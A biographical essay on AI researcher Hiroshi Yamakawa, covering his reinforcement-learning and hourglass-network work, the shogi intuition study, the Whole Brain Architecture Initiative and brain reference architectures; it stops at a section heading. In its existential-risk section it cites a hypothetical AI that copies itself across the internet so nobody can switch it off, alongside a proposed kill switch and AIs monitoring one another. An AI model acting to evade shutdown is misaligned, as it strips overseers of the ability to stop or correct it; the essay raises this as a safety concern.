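# Hiroshi Yamakawa: a career from Fujitsu Laboratories to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and the AI Alignment Network

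## Training and the Fujitsu years, 1987 to 2013

Hiroshi Yamakawa, born in 1965, is a Japanese artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on machines that learn as the brain does. As of 2026, he is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering. KAKEN's *Yamakawa Hiroshi*, his entry in the national database of research grants, also lists posts at the research institute RIKEN, the University of Electro-Communications and Tamagawa University. According to his own profile, he chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes brain-inspired AI, and is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN).

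Most of his technical work uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

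Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The hard part is that rewards can be delayed. A chess program may get its only reward at the end of the game, forty moves after the move that mattered, so it must estimate along the way how good each position is. Researchers call this estimate a value.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee, at about human level. A program that only plays shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess, is not AGI, however well it plays. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Yamakawa turned to alignment late in his career, but he started with a question close to it, how people acquire their values.

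### From physics to neural networks

Yamakawa earned a physics degree at Tokyo University of Science in 1987 and a master's in physics at the University of Tokyo in 1989, then switched to electronic engineering for his doctorate there. These dates come from the biography published with *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* ("What happens when AI surpasses humanity?") (Ono, 2015), an interview on a website of the advertising company Dentsu.

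In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa recalled his reasons for the move. In high school he hesitated between physics and psychology. He first heard about AI as a fourth-year undergraduate during the 1980s boom, when researchers described the world in symbols and tried to produce intelligence by manipulating them. "I could not accept symbolic AI," he said, and he stayed with physics. By the end of the decade neural networks were attracting attention, and Geoffrey Hinton's group was among those active in the field. Yamakawa switched to neural networks in 1989, on what he calls intuition.

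Yamakawa gave a fuller objection to symbols much later, in his 2017 lecture *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"). He points out that a system that knows only how symbols relate to one another is confined to language, like a dictionary whose entries lead only to other entries. People also tie words to concepts, and concepts to what they sense. It is hard to tell how much of this he had worked out in 1989.

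Yamakawa's doctoral thesis shows that he had doubts about AI at the time, with a section on its limits as early as page 5. The thesis, *強化学習に基づく知能システム* ("Intelligent System Based on Reinforcement Learning"; Yamakawa, 1992), earned him a doctorate in engineering on 30 March 1992. Its subtitle describes it as a study of a pattern-processing intelligent machine that uses a value system. In pattern processing, the alternative to symbol processing, the machine works on arrays of raw numbers, such as an image, without ready-made concepts. Reinforcement learning appears to supply the value system, as the machine learns from rewards which situations are worth reaching. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that he took up reinforcement learning around 1990 because he wanted to know how people form their values.

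Others were on the same track. In 1989 Chris Watkins, in a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, had introduced Q-learning, which became one of the standard methods of the field. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a: its estimate of the total reward to come if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

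Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the early actions that led to it.

Yamakawa says it took him about two years to find out about Watkins, because news did not yet travel over the internet. His reaction was, "Ah, there are people out there thinking the same thing." The only source for this story is his own recollection, and it points to a shared question but does not establish that the thesis contained an equivalent algorithm.

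### Hourglass networks and a robot

In 1992 Yamakawa joined Fujitsu Laboratories, the computer maker's research arm. He told Ono that he worked there on connecting and stacking several neural networks. From 1994 he took part, on Fujitsu's behalf, in Real World Computing, a programme of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The programme dealt with the incomplete and ambiguous information that comes from cameras and microphones, whereas the ministry's previous big project, the Fifth Generation Computer, had relied on logic.

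The networks he stacked were hourglass networks, now better known as autoencoders. For a picture of 400 pixels, such a network might have 400 units in the first layer, 10 in the middle layer and 400 in the last. The last layer is trained to reproduce the first by reducing the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt copy x̂. Ten numbers cannot encode 400 independent ones, so the copy is accurate only if the network uses regularities in the pictures, such as pixels that change together when a head turns. The ten numbers in the middle then serve as a compact internal representation of the picture, which the network learns without labels and no programmer designed.

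The idea was already in use in Japan. In *Extraction of the Nonlinear Global Coordinate System of a Manifold*, Irie and Kawato (1990) used a five-layer hourglass network. The additional layers on either side of the narrow middle layer let the network represent curved relationships, so it could describe a point on a bent sheet with two numbers instead of three.

In 1995, Yamakawa and his co-authors tried to arrange hourglass networks in a hierarchy, in a paper whose title translates as "Autonomous acquisition of internal representations by hierarchical hourglass neural networks". In a hierarchy, the compressed description from one stage can serve as the input to the next, so later stages can combine simple patterns into larger ones, such as edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Deep networks for vision later worked in much this way. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that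 in the 1995 work he "only managed to come up with a rudimentary model".

In 1997 Takashi Suehiro, Hironobu Takahashi and Yamakawa presented a robot system for handing over objects at the annual conference of the Robotics Society of Japan. It ran on what they called an agent network. In such designs, many small programs, each with a narrow job, exchange messages, and these exchanges produce the robot's behaviour. In his 2017 lecture, Yamakawa described the agent network only briefly, as an architecture for intelligent processing based on recognition.

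Together, the thesis, the hourglasses and the agent network cover much of what a learning agent needs: ways to choose actions, form representations and connect components. In the lecture, Yamakawa puts all three on one slide, under a heading about wanting to build a general intelligence that could run on learning alone. He calls reinforcement learning plus deep learning "my dream of the 1990s", and writes that the parts existed but he could not join them as learning systems at the time.

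He gives no reason on that slide, but elsewhere in the lecture he explains why the whole field had to wait. Nobody can say how an infant recognises objects, so nobody can program the ability. A machine has to learn it from data, which takes more computing power than was available in earlier decades. He also describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, as an obstacle until deep learning provided a working model of it. His example of the two halves coming together is the Deep Q-Network of 2015, in which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used a deep network to estimate Watkins's Q directly from the screen images of Atari games.

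Yamakawa says even less about the next decade. He writes on the slide that such basic research was not possible in the 2000s. He again gives no reason, and blaming Fujitsu's budget or the low standing of neural networks in those years would be a guess.

### Delegated votes

Yamakawa's publications from the late 2000s also include work on pooling opinions. Yamakawa, Maruhashi and Nakao (2007), in *Modeling A Stepwise Voting System utilizing Mutually Unrestricted Commission Network*, start from the problem that few members of unions, shareholders' meetings and residents' associations have time to study every question, so the keen ones decide. Absent members can appoint a proxy, but the proxy has to be someone who will vote, and many members know nobody suitable, so they leave their vote to the chair.

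The proposal lets every member split a vote freely among options and other members, whether or not those members vote themselves. Votes then flow through the network, in what people now often call liquid democracy. Let W be the matrix of everyone's delegations and f(t) the list of votes that each member and each option receives at step t. Everyone starts with one vote, and

f(t + 1) = r W f(t)

with r between 0 and 1. The final tally is the sum of f(t) over all steps. In the simulations r was 0.8, so a vote lost a fifth of its weight with each further link. The loss also makes loops harmless: if two members delegate to each other, their votes circulate and fade.

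But delegated votes reach an option only if someone at the end of the chain votes. The second half of the method therefore selects a member for the chair to approach in each round, choosing the one whose direct vote would most increase the total reaching the options. If a member has delegated heavily to someone who has already voted, that member's own vote would add little, so the method tends to pick people with different views next.

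Yamakawa and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated voters placed along a single line of values, with a majority near one end and a minority near the other. Each voter knew the values of ten others, chosen at random, and divided the delegation among them to match their own preferences as closely as possible. Averaged over 100 such networks, four selected voters collected more than half of all the votes, and ten collected 37. The tally from six selected voters matched the spread of opinion in the whole group about as well as an ordinary count of 25 voters picked at random. The benefit became clear once each voter had more than five acquaintances and levelled off at about fifteen, but with three or fewer the method may have done harm.

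These conditions are generous, since real people do not know ten colleagues' values exactly and few disputes fall along a single dimension. According to the 2007 paper, the assumption that trust passes along a chain also needs more discussion, because a member may trust one person's expertise and share another's values. In a sole-authored sequel, *多段委任投票の公正化を促進する有力投票者推薦* ("Recommending influential voters to make multi-step proxy voting fairer"), Yamakawa (2009) found that a small number of votes could still predict the whole group's preferences as the group grew, provided that each member's circle of acquaintances grew with it. The subject is far from hourglass networks, but values are again central, as the 2007 paper deliberately covers the pooling of value judgements and not of knowledge.

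### The shogi project

Yamakawa returned to brain research through the board game shogi. In 2006 Kunio Yonenaga, the chairman of the Japan Shogi Association, lectured at RIKEN on shogi and the human brain. According to the RIKEN Brain Science Institute, a conversation afterwards with the neuroscientist Masao Ito led to a study group that brought in people from Fujitsu. The joint project began in April 2007, according to Asia Research News.

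The project investigated how experts can see a good move at once. Chess experiments in the 1940s had shown that world-class players tend to think of the best move early in their deliberation, while ordinary players may think of it at any point. Shogi professionals made good subjects because, as the RIKEN Brain Science Institute's *The Connections between Shogi and Brain Science* notes, they can play without touching a piece and can explain afterwards what they were considering. One team recorded brain waves and another ran psychological experiments. The third, under Keiji Tanaka, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow to show which brain regions are active.

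The 2011 RIKEN NEWS article *直観をつかさどる脳の神秘* ("The mystery of the brain that governs intuition") describes the third team's experiments. Professionals and strong amateurs first saw pictures of shogi positions, randomly arranged pieces, chess boards, faces and landscapes for a fifth of a second each. The precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that processes spatial information, became more active only in professionals, and only for realistic shogi positions.

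The players then worked on 180 checkmate problems made for the study. They saw each problem for one second and had two seconds to choose among four answers, one of which was "don't know". They also reported how confident they were and whether the problem looked familiar, so that the researchers could separate intuition from luck and memory. Professionals got about 70 percent right. Their caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that researchers had linked mainly with movement, was active while they worked. It was not clearly active in amateurs, or in professionals when they only had to locate the opponent's king. In professionals, activity in the precuneus and the caudate rose and fell together, twice as strongly as in the king-finding task, and those with more caudate activity answered more problems correctly.

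Tanaka concluded that the precuneus takes in the position and the caudate produces the move, but the evidence is correlational. The caudate did not become active when professionals had up to eight seconds, which suggests that it serves only quick answers. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the longer trials used problems that the players had already got wrong, so the problems differed in difficulty as well as in the time allowed.

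The results left open whether professionals were born with unusual brains. RIKEN's *素人でも訓練によりプロ棋士と同じ直観的思考回路を持てる* (2012) ("Even novices can acquire professionals' intuitive circuit through training") reports a follow-up in which 20 people with no experience of shogi practised a simplified version for four months. Activity in their cortex did not change, but activity absent early in the training later appeared in the caudate, which suggests that the professionals' circuit comes from practice rather than birth.

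Xiaohong Wan, Hironori Nakatani, Kenichi Ueno, Takeshi Asamizuya, Kang Cheng and Keiji Tanaka published the main findings in *Science* on 21 January 2011. Yamakawa is not among them, nor is he named on the other papers and talks that the RIKEN Brain Science Institute lists for Tanaka's team. In its slides, Fujitsu Laboratories (2016) credited the discoveries to RIKEN and described Fujitsu's role as examining the characteristics of the measurement data. Fujitsu hoped that research on expert thinking would help engineers keep large computer systems running. Yamakawa described his own part to Ono only as involvement, from about 2007, in research that used neuroscience experiments to explain intuition.

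In the 2017 lecture Yamakawa interprets the shogi research by contrasting the program, which searches widely and deeply by brute calculation, with the professional, who grasps the position quickly, thinks of a few promising moves and reads ahead only along those. He attributes grasping the position to the frontal lobe and the precuneus, and thinking of moves to the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the caudate). He classes both as induction, knowledge drawn from many past cases. On this account, intuition comes from separate but connected parts of the brain, each trained by experience. Yamakawa had been unable to build a system of this kind in the 1990s. In the summer of 2013 he began to discuss with two other researchers, Yuuji Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo, whether deep learning and neuroscience had advanced far enough to try again.

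## The Dwango laboratory and the founding of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, 2013 to 2019

Ichisugi worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a government research institute, and Matsuo at the University of Tokyo. The three turned their talks into an open study group to bring together people from AI, neuroscience and cognitive science. It first met on 19 December 2013. According to Yamakawa's 2017 lecture, the group met 16 times up to October 2016, with about 200 people at each meeting. Its Facebook group had over 3,600 members by then, and over 4,300 when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute in April 2017.

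### The hypothesis and the case for it

The group studied the whole brain architecture (WBA) approach, which means building human-like AGI by connecting machine-learning modules the way brain regions connect. A module is a program that learns one kind of task, such as recognising objects. In the lecture, Yamakawa sets out the approach's central hypothesis that the brain combines machine learners in a fixed way, each with a well-defined function, and that engineers can build a general-purpose intelligent machine at or above human level by combining artificial learners in imitation of the brain.

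This combines a claim about biology with a claim about engineering, and someone could accept the first but doubt the second. The brain may be modular, but its abilities may still depend on details inside each region that a wiring diagram leaves out. Yamakawa's working rule in response is to start with the coarsest possible model and add detail only where it proves necessary. He does not aim to understand the brain completely or to copy it cell by cell.

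Deep learning had filled the biggest gap, the neocortex, and Yamakawa's *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために* (2016) ("Learning from the brain how generality emerges") explained why that region matters so much. The neocortex's local circuits have nearly the same six layers everywhere, yet different areas do different jobs depending on the signals they receive, so one good learning method might cover a large part of the brain. Engineers already had candidate models for some other regions. Reinforcement learning resembles what the basal ganglia do, and researchers were modelling the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, as a perceptron, a simple early neural network.

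Neuroscience had also improved. Researchers used to know a fair amount about the behaviour of the whole brain and of a few cells at a time, but little about the levels in between. By 2016 they could record about 1,000 neurons at once in animals, and they were mapping the connectome, the brain's wiring. Yamakawa thought that a connectome of medium detail could correspond to a diagram of hundreds of modules. He told the Future of Life Institute that deep learning could partly explain about half of what the neocortex does and, "for argument's sake", that a third of the whole job was done. These fractions are unreliable, because nobody knows how much the partial explanations leave out, and researchers probably modelled the easier regions first.

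Yamakawa contrasted "child" AI, which learns from data to recognise things and to move, with "adult" AI, which reasons by combining pieces of knowledge. A general system needs both. The more kinds of task it faces, the less data it has for each, and if it must act immediately it can't collect more, so it has to reason from what it already knows. But deep networks store knowledge as patterns spread over many numbers, whereas traditional reasoning programs work on symbols. In the 2016 article, Yamakawa suggested either translating the patterns into symbols first or reasoning on the patterns directly. He had not yet seen any research linking direct reasoning on patterns to the brain, so neuroscience had little to offer on the problem where AI most needed its help, though he expected that to change.

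His first argument for copying the brain anyway is that an AI with a human-like design should behave more like a person and hold values closer to human values, so people would find it easier to understand and talk to. He thinks this would help even with a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of humans. He gives the example of an AI that looks after children, which has to understand what a child feels.

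However, human brains also produce cruelty and greed, so resemblance alone guarantees little. Yamakawa also told Ono in 2015 that once an AI starts to design its successors, they might not resemble the brain, so the argument covers only the first few generations. This fits the aim he gives in the lecture, to make the *earliest* AGI kind to everyone, but it doesn't explain why later ones would stay kind.

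His second argument is that if the brain serves as the common plan, many people can work on different parts of it and nobody could easily claim the result as their own, so AGI would become a shared good. The plan also helps large volunteer projects, where modules that work separately may not fit together. In the 2016 article he proposes that developers who disagree should prefer whichever design is closer to the brain. They can also check the brain for functions they have forgotten to build.

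But a company with more computers can get more out of the same open code, and Yamakawa invites companies in one of his lecture slides to use the results to become more competitive.

### A laboratory paid for by a video site

The funding for a laboratory came about through computer shogi. Nobuo Kawakami, an engineering graduate of Kyoto University, founded the internet company Dwango in 1997, according to a biography hosted by the university. Dwango's main business was Niconico, a video site on which viewers post comments, but it also ran the Den'ousen, a series of matches between shogi professionals and computer programs. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Kawakami saw the professionals finding it increasingly hard to win and began to think about opening an AI laboratory. In 2014 Kawakami attended the third meeting of the study group.

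The Dwango AI Laboratory opened in October 2014 with Yamakawa as director, which ended his 22 years at Fujitsu. By his own account, he "received an offer" after Kawakami attended the seminar, though some biographies credit Yamakawa with founding the laboratory.

Dwango treated the laboratory as a long-term investment. Small teams worked on AGI, and Yamakawa saw the laboratory as a flagship that would attract talented people and work with universities. One project studied intuitive physics, the understanding of objects that infants acquire without being taught, such as that an unsupported cup falls. Josh Tenenbaum's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started this line of research. Yamakawa joined in because he thought an AI that did not acquire such knowledge as a child does would not develop as a human does. The laboratory also helped with the General AI Challenge, a competition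 run by the AI company GoodAI.

Yamakawa's time as director ended in 2019, and that summer he joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, as Shimizu reported in *Activity Report for 2019* (2019). It is unclear what became of the Dwango laboratory. It may or may not have become Dwango Media Village, a research group at the company whose projects include generating mahjong hands, converting voices and analysing team strategy in the video game *Splatoon*. This work is much closer to Dwango's business than AGI was.

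### The non-profit and its tools

The study group also led to a non-profit, WBAI. Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016), in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, date its founding to August 2015 and describe its work as teaching, building software and helping research communities communicate. Yamakawa became its chair. The vice-chairs were Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, who later also took part in ALIGN.

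Yamakawa wanted the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), which promoted open research, to be a non-profit because a private owner of whole brain architecture (WBA) might not use it for the public's benefit. He ran both WBAI and the Dwango laboratory, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the laboratory supported WBAI as well as developing WBA itself.

WBAI held its first hackathon in September 2015, and the student winners went to a conference on brain-inspired AI in Lyon that November. A second hackathon ran from 8 to 10 October 2016. Between events, volunteers talked on Slack and met every other week. WBAI hoped to build a community of 10,000 engineers.

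WBAI developed BriCA so that developers could join their modules. It has two main parts: the BriCA language, which describes which module connects to which, regardless of the computer that will run them, and the BriCA core, which allocates the computing power the connected modules need to run and learn. A developer could in principle replace the module for one brain region and leave the rest of the design alone. A separate program, BriCAmon, displays the architecture. WBAI also began work on a connectome-based reference design, a forerunner of the brain reference architecture that Yamakawa later developed.

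Life in Silico, a virtual world built with the game engine Unity, gave the modules something to learn from. An AI agent can move about in it and learn from what happens. Yamakawa advertised it as a simulator for the 1,000 days in which an AI grows to the age of three. It came with ready-made deep learning methods so that people without a laboratory could try it, an aim he called "democratising AGI". By the time of the 2017 lecture, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI had environments of their own, so WBAI was competing with much richer organisations.

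Yamakawa writes on one slide of the lecture that, with many people adding parts to a shared brain-like design, they could suddenly notice that AGI is already complete. He presents this as a strength of collaborative development, but it is also a serious safety weakness, because nobody would know which addition required a pause and a check.

### Editor and ethics

Yamakawa was also deputy editor of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and its editor-in-chief from 2016 to 2018. In 2017 he planned a series on the singularity, the point at which AI starts to design better AI and progress outpaces people. He told the Future of Life Institute that the press liked to stir up controversy about the singularity, and that he wanted AI specialists to discuss the technical questions calmly, even if they could not agree.

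Matsuo headed the society's ethics committee, which Yamakawa dates to May 2015. Most of its guidelines concern researchers' duty to contribute to humanity and society, but under the ninth, future AI should follow the same ethical principles as the researchers. This is a clear enough goal for alignment, but the guideline doesn't explain how to build a machine that meets it.

### EcSIA and the forecasts

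In July 2015 Yamakawa wrote a short description of the future he wanted, an ecosystem of shared intelligent agents that he called EcSIA. Humans, some of them augmented by technology, would live with publicly owned AIs in a society as vast and complicated as nature. Everyone would receive a share of the wealth it produced.

The AIs' main job would be to balance each person's happiness against the survival of humanity. Yamakawa told Ono that the two conflict because individuals might be happier if everyone became alike and got along, but uniform groups die out easily. A species needs variety to survive, and doing things differently is not always comfortable.

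Versions of the EcSIA proposal differ on how much power people would keep. In the Japanese text, people cannot fully understand the ecosystem but control it loosely. In the full English transcript, they control its "basic directions", while society lives "under the purview of a superintelligence". Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an edited version of the same interview, replaces "purview" with "support", which greatly changes the superintelligence's role from supervising people to helping them. Even controlling the ecosystem's basic directions would be hard if nobody understood it, because people would need to tell where it was heading.

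Yamakawa expected human-level AGI fairly soon. He recalled predicting it for 2023 in a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues around 2011 or 2012. WBAI's official goal was about 2030, an average of estimates by people involved in the organisation. Such people presumably expect AGI earlier than most researchers do, and Yamakawa admitted that an organisation promoting AGI was not going to say it might take 100 years. The Future of Life Institute had asked him for the odds of AGI by various dates, but he gave only dates. His forecasts are therefore hard to judge afterwards, since he might have meant a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance.

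Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, had predicted that AI would equal one person by 2029 and all of humanity by about 2045. Yamakawa thought this second step might take days or months. He reasoned from computer shogi, where one or a few programmers making steady improvements had still taken programs from the level of the best humans to far above it in a few years. He expected AGI to attract much more investment, and many copies of it could do AI research around the clock.

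This argument leaves a large gap between copying one researcher and matching billions of people. If each copy needs as much hardware as the first, a few months is far too short to build the computers, so the short forecast depends on the early copies finding far more efficient programs. Yamakawa allowed for such a bottleneck, giving electricity as an example. In 2015 he had also described a more gradual change, telling Ono that the singularity would probably be an era lasting from several years to well over a decade, because people and machines would speed up research together before machines could do it alone. He hoped for a "soft" singularity that people would notice only once it was over, with nobody worse off.

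### How many people can destroy the world?

The Dwango laboratory's website discussed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and used Easter Island as an analogy. When the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa about the greatest existential risk of the century, he cited the number of decision-makers able to wipe out humanity.

He asked readers to imagine people with bamboo spears spread over a large field. They might kill one another, but they would be very unlikely to kill everyone. If they were in a small room with bombs instead, any one of them could kill everybody. Ten people might manage to watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He thought it inevitable that humanity would at times be able to destroy itself and unable to prevent it, because technology makes weapons stronger and the world smaller, and defences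 usually come after the weapons they are meant to stop. AIs that make their own decisions would increase the number of actors.

Yamakawa suggested that one could calculate a "half-life" for humanity from this number, though he did not work it out in the interview. The following formula and figures are an illustration. Suppose that n actors each have a small, independent chance p per year of destroying humanity. The chance that humanity survives t years is (1 − p)^(nt), which is close to e^(−npt). This falls to one half when

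t ≈ ln 2 / (np) ≈ 0.7 / (np)

With p at one in a million per year, the half-lives are:

| Actors able to destroy humanity | Half-life |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 69,000 years |
| 1,000 | 690 years |
| 100,000 | 7 years |
| 10 million | 25 days |

Yamakawa used ten million actors as an example. To give that many actors a half-life of 1,000 years, p would have to be about one in 14 billion.

The weakest assumption is that p stays the same in every row. If people in a small room restrain one another and those in a crowd cannot, p rises with n, and the bottom rows understate the risk. A defence that stops 99 attempts out of 100 would lengthen the last half-life from 25 days to about seven years, which is better but hardly safe. The actors also differ, and a few reckless ones can matter more than thousands of careful ones. Yamakawa knew that such additions would complicate the calculation and said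 of the exercise, "I am not sure how valuable it would be." I think it is valuable for showing that more actors make things worse unless each becomes safer at least as fast as their number grows.

Yamakawa's own warnings make WBAI's mission look dangerous. He warned that AI could help many countries acquire intercontinental missiles and could make nanotechnology deadly, yet he promoted AGI, wanted everyone to have it, and presented WBA as a candidate for the fastest route to it. Open development may prevent one owner from dominating everybody else, but by his own argument it also risks giving more people access to a dangerous technology.

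Yamakawa argued that AGI could also reduce the danger. It would speed up science, including work on environmental problems and food, and, most importantly, could help people settle in space. If humanity's habitat became much larger than the range of its weapons, no single actor could kill everyone, and the calculation above would no longer apply. But he accepted Stephen Hawking's warning that a dangerous period would come before humanity spread into space, so AGI might make the weapons available before it helped people settle there.

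In the meantime, he expected governments, companies and bodies such as the United Nations to control AI, with some AIs monitoring others. At a government forum in Tokyo in March 2017, he suggested a network kill switch for AI that runs on internet servers. Two years earlier, he had told Ono about a warning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AI whose only goal is to win at chess might copy itself over the internet so that nobody could switch it off. A kill switch would have to work against such an AI. Yamakawa thought that safety research should start at once, and he conceded that there was still no good strategy for complete safety.

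Yamakawa also suggested a more radical way to lower the risk, which he called a very personal view. If the purpose of humanity is to spread intelligence through space, then AIs, genetically modified beings or even microbes that later evolve intelligence could carry it on, and many more futures would count as success. But this lowers the risk largely by changing what has to survive, without making people any safer. Yamakawa said that this approach would literally mean "abandoning humanity".

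In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), Yamakawa considers an AI system that keeps the peace between human societies. The system would have to run continuously and stably, and it would need a way to intervene based on a common value. All of humanity would first have to agree on at least a minimal common value.

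## Brain-inspired research at the University of Tokyo, 2019 to 2026

Yamakawa had a post at the University of Tokyo before he left Dwango. KAKEN lists him as a visiting researcher at the Graduate School of Medicine from 2017 to 2019 and again in 2021, a project researcher at the Graduate School of Engineering in 2022, and a principal researcher there from 2023. It includes only posts under which he took part in grants, which is presumably why it does not place him in engineering in 2019, when he joined Matsuo's laboratory. The medical post appears to be connected to a grant on brain information dynamics, under which Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN led work on running many modules in parallel. As of 2026, Yamakawa is also a senior visiting researcher at RIKEN's Center for Biosystems Dynamics Research.

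Since June 2022 he has led his own project, described in KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*. It is worth 74.36 million yen, roughly half a million dollars, and runs to March 2027. Matsuo is the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, on several of Yamakawa's papers from these years, including a 2024 roadmap for completing the whole brain architecture and a brain-based design for imagination. *Comprehensive technology map to define reaching human-level AI* (Yamakawa and Matsuo, 2023) addresses how to tell that AI has reached human level, a question that matters for any target date.

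### A plan that programmers can follow

Yamakawa was the sole author of the main paper of this period, *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), which Dwango helped to fund. He knew of no single theory that covers all of intelligence, so he expected an AGI to combine many learning modules, with far too many possible combinations to try. For example, 20 modules with ten candidate methods each give 10²⁰ designs, even before counting the ways to connect the modules. Computers could search the designs automatically, but Yamakawa thought that nobody could get enough computing power for the time being. He proposed considering only designs close to the brain, since the brain is a general intelligence that already works.

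Few people know the vast neuroscience literature well and can also write large programs, so Yamakawa divides the work. People who know the brain write a standard description of it, the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers build software from that description without having to master neuroscience.

A BRA has two parts. The brain information flow (BIF) records the wiring as a directed graph. Each node is a circuit, which can be as large as the whole visual cortex, and each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals one way. The entries give details such as the species, the chemical the cells use to signal, whether they excite or inhibit their targets, and the number of cells or fibres. The BIF is not specific to any task. The hypothetical component diagram (HCD) gives a hypothesis about what each circuit computes for a given task and what its signals mean, in a notation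 that software engineers already use. Rival HCDs can share the same wiring.

Yamakawa describes the brain at the mesoscopic level, between whole regions and the insides of cells. A diagram that only joined "hippocampus" to "cerebellum" would give a programmer too little detail to reproduce behaviour, while a model of every neuron's metabolism would be hard to design and take a lot of computing power to run. The finest unit in the BIF is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. A receiving neuron can biochemically recognise the type of neuron contacting it but cannot distinguish between neurons in the same uniform circuit, so a program can treat their output as one kind of signal. Yamakawa adds that in some well-studied regions, the variables in existing computational models correspond to uniform circuits.

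His worked example is the basal ganglia, which he matches to a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. A critic estimates the value V(s) of each situation, and an actor chooses what to do. After each step the program computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between what happened and what the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic's estimate for the old situation was 5, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation worth 6. With γ at 0.9, δ is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The result was better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate of the old situation and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. A negative δ has the opposite effect.

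One of the uniform circuits in the BIF is the matrix of the striatum, part of the main input area of the basal ganglia. In the HCD, its function is to calculate action values. Another circuit is the substantia nigra pars compacta, a cluster of cells that releases dopamine, and its function in the HCD is to calculate δ. The dopamine pathway in the BIF therefore corresponds to the error signal in the HCD. Two more circuits are matched to components in the same way. A programmer could build the learner from the HCD without knowing about dopamine, and a neuroscientist could check whether δ in the program rises and falls as dopamine does in an animal.

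The basal ganglia are an easy case, though, because researchers had linked them to reinforcement learning since the mid-1990s. The example shows that the format can represent a known answer, but for most of the brain the answer is unknown.

### Working out what a region does

Yamakawa's method for those regions is Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID), which has three steps.

In Step 1, preparation, the researchers work on three tasks in parallel because each affects the others. They record the wiring in and around the region as a BIF. They check that at least one component diagram could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. They also decide the region's boundaries and its top-level function, the job it does as a whole.

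In Step 2, they break that function down into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of, matching the smaller functions to the circuits and connections in the BIF. Each result is a candidate HCD.

In step 3, the researchers reject candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, cognitive psychology, evolution or development. For example, if circuit A sends signals to B and B to C, but no connection leads back to A, a candidate in which C corrects A's mistakes cannot be right, even if it would work well as a program. Any surviving HCD gives each circuit a function and each connection a meaning.

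Researchers usually find out what neurons do by looking for activity that follows something in the outside world, such as a reward or the animal's position. This works best near the senses and muscles. Deeper in the brain, activity mixes so many kinds of information that it is hard to interpret. SCID instead relies on a top-level function and wiring data, which researchers can get for almost the entire brain, at least in rodents. Yamakawa and his co-workers first used it to identify the part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that tracks position from the animal's own movements. They then applied it to signals between areas of the neocortex.

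Wiring is hard to use for ruling out proposed functions in the neocortex, because its local circuits look so alike. The analysis there depends heavily on the top-level function the researchers choose, and a wrong choice could still produce a tidy diagram. Yamakawa concedes that breaking a brain down as if an engineer had designed it may not work, but he defends the approach by arguing that evolution selects mechanisms that serve a purpose.

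The wiring data have gaps too. Yamakawa uses human data mainly for the neocortex and fills in other regions with data from monkeys and rodents, so he calls the result "chimeric". In 2021 there was no comprehensive count of human neurons by region.

### Checking the resemblance

Developers who tune a program until it works can easily make it less like the brain. Yamakawa therefore checks biological plausibility in two stages. Adequacy is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience. As a rule, a new BIF entry needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article. An HCD must be able to perform the region's function in a way that fits the known wiring and activity.

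Fidelity is the agreement between the software and the BRA, and Yamakawa lists four ways to assess it:

- whether the program's structure matches the BIF
- whether each component behaves as the HCD specifies, for example in its timing
- whether the component's activity resembles that of real neurons
- how well the whole program performs

Developers could also disable part of the program and see whether it fails in the same way as a patient with a brain injury. That would be a demanding test, because there is no reason to expect a program tuned only to succeed to fail the way a person does.

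Yamakawa gives no formula for combining these into one score. The database deliberately accepts HCDs that contradict one another, so that good ideas are not lost too early. Some HCDs must therefore be wrong, and a program with perfect fidelity to one of those may not work like the brain.

Fidelity scores have a practical use in what Yamakawa calls merge development. Two teams that build programs for different tasks may each write their own version of the same circuit. They can use the BIF to see which components correspond, then keep the more faithful one or write a new one that combines the strengths of both. The whole approach depends on merging to turn a collection of single-task programs into a general intelligence, but in 2021 merging was still a plan.

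### One mathematical language for the whole brain

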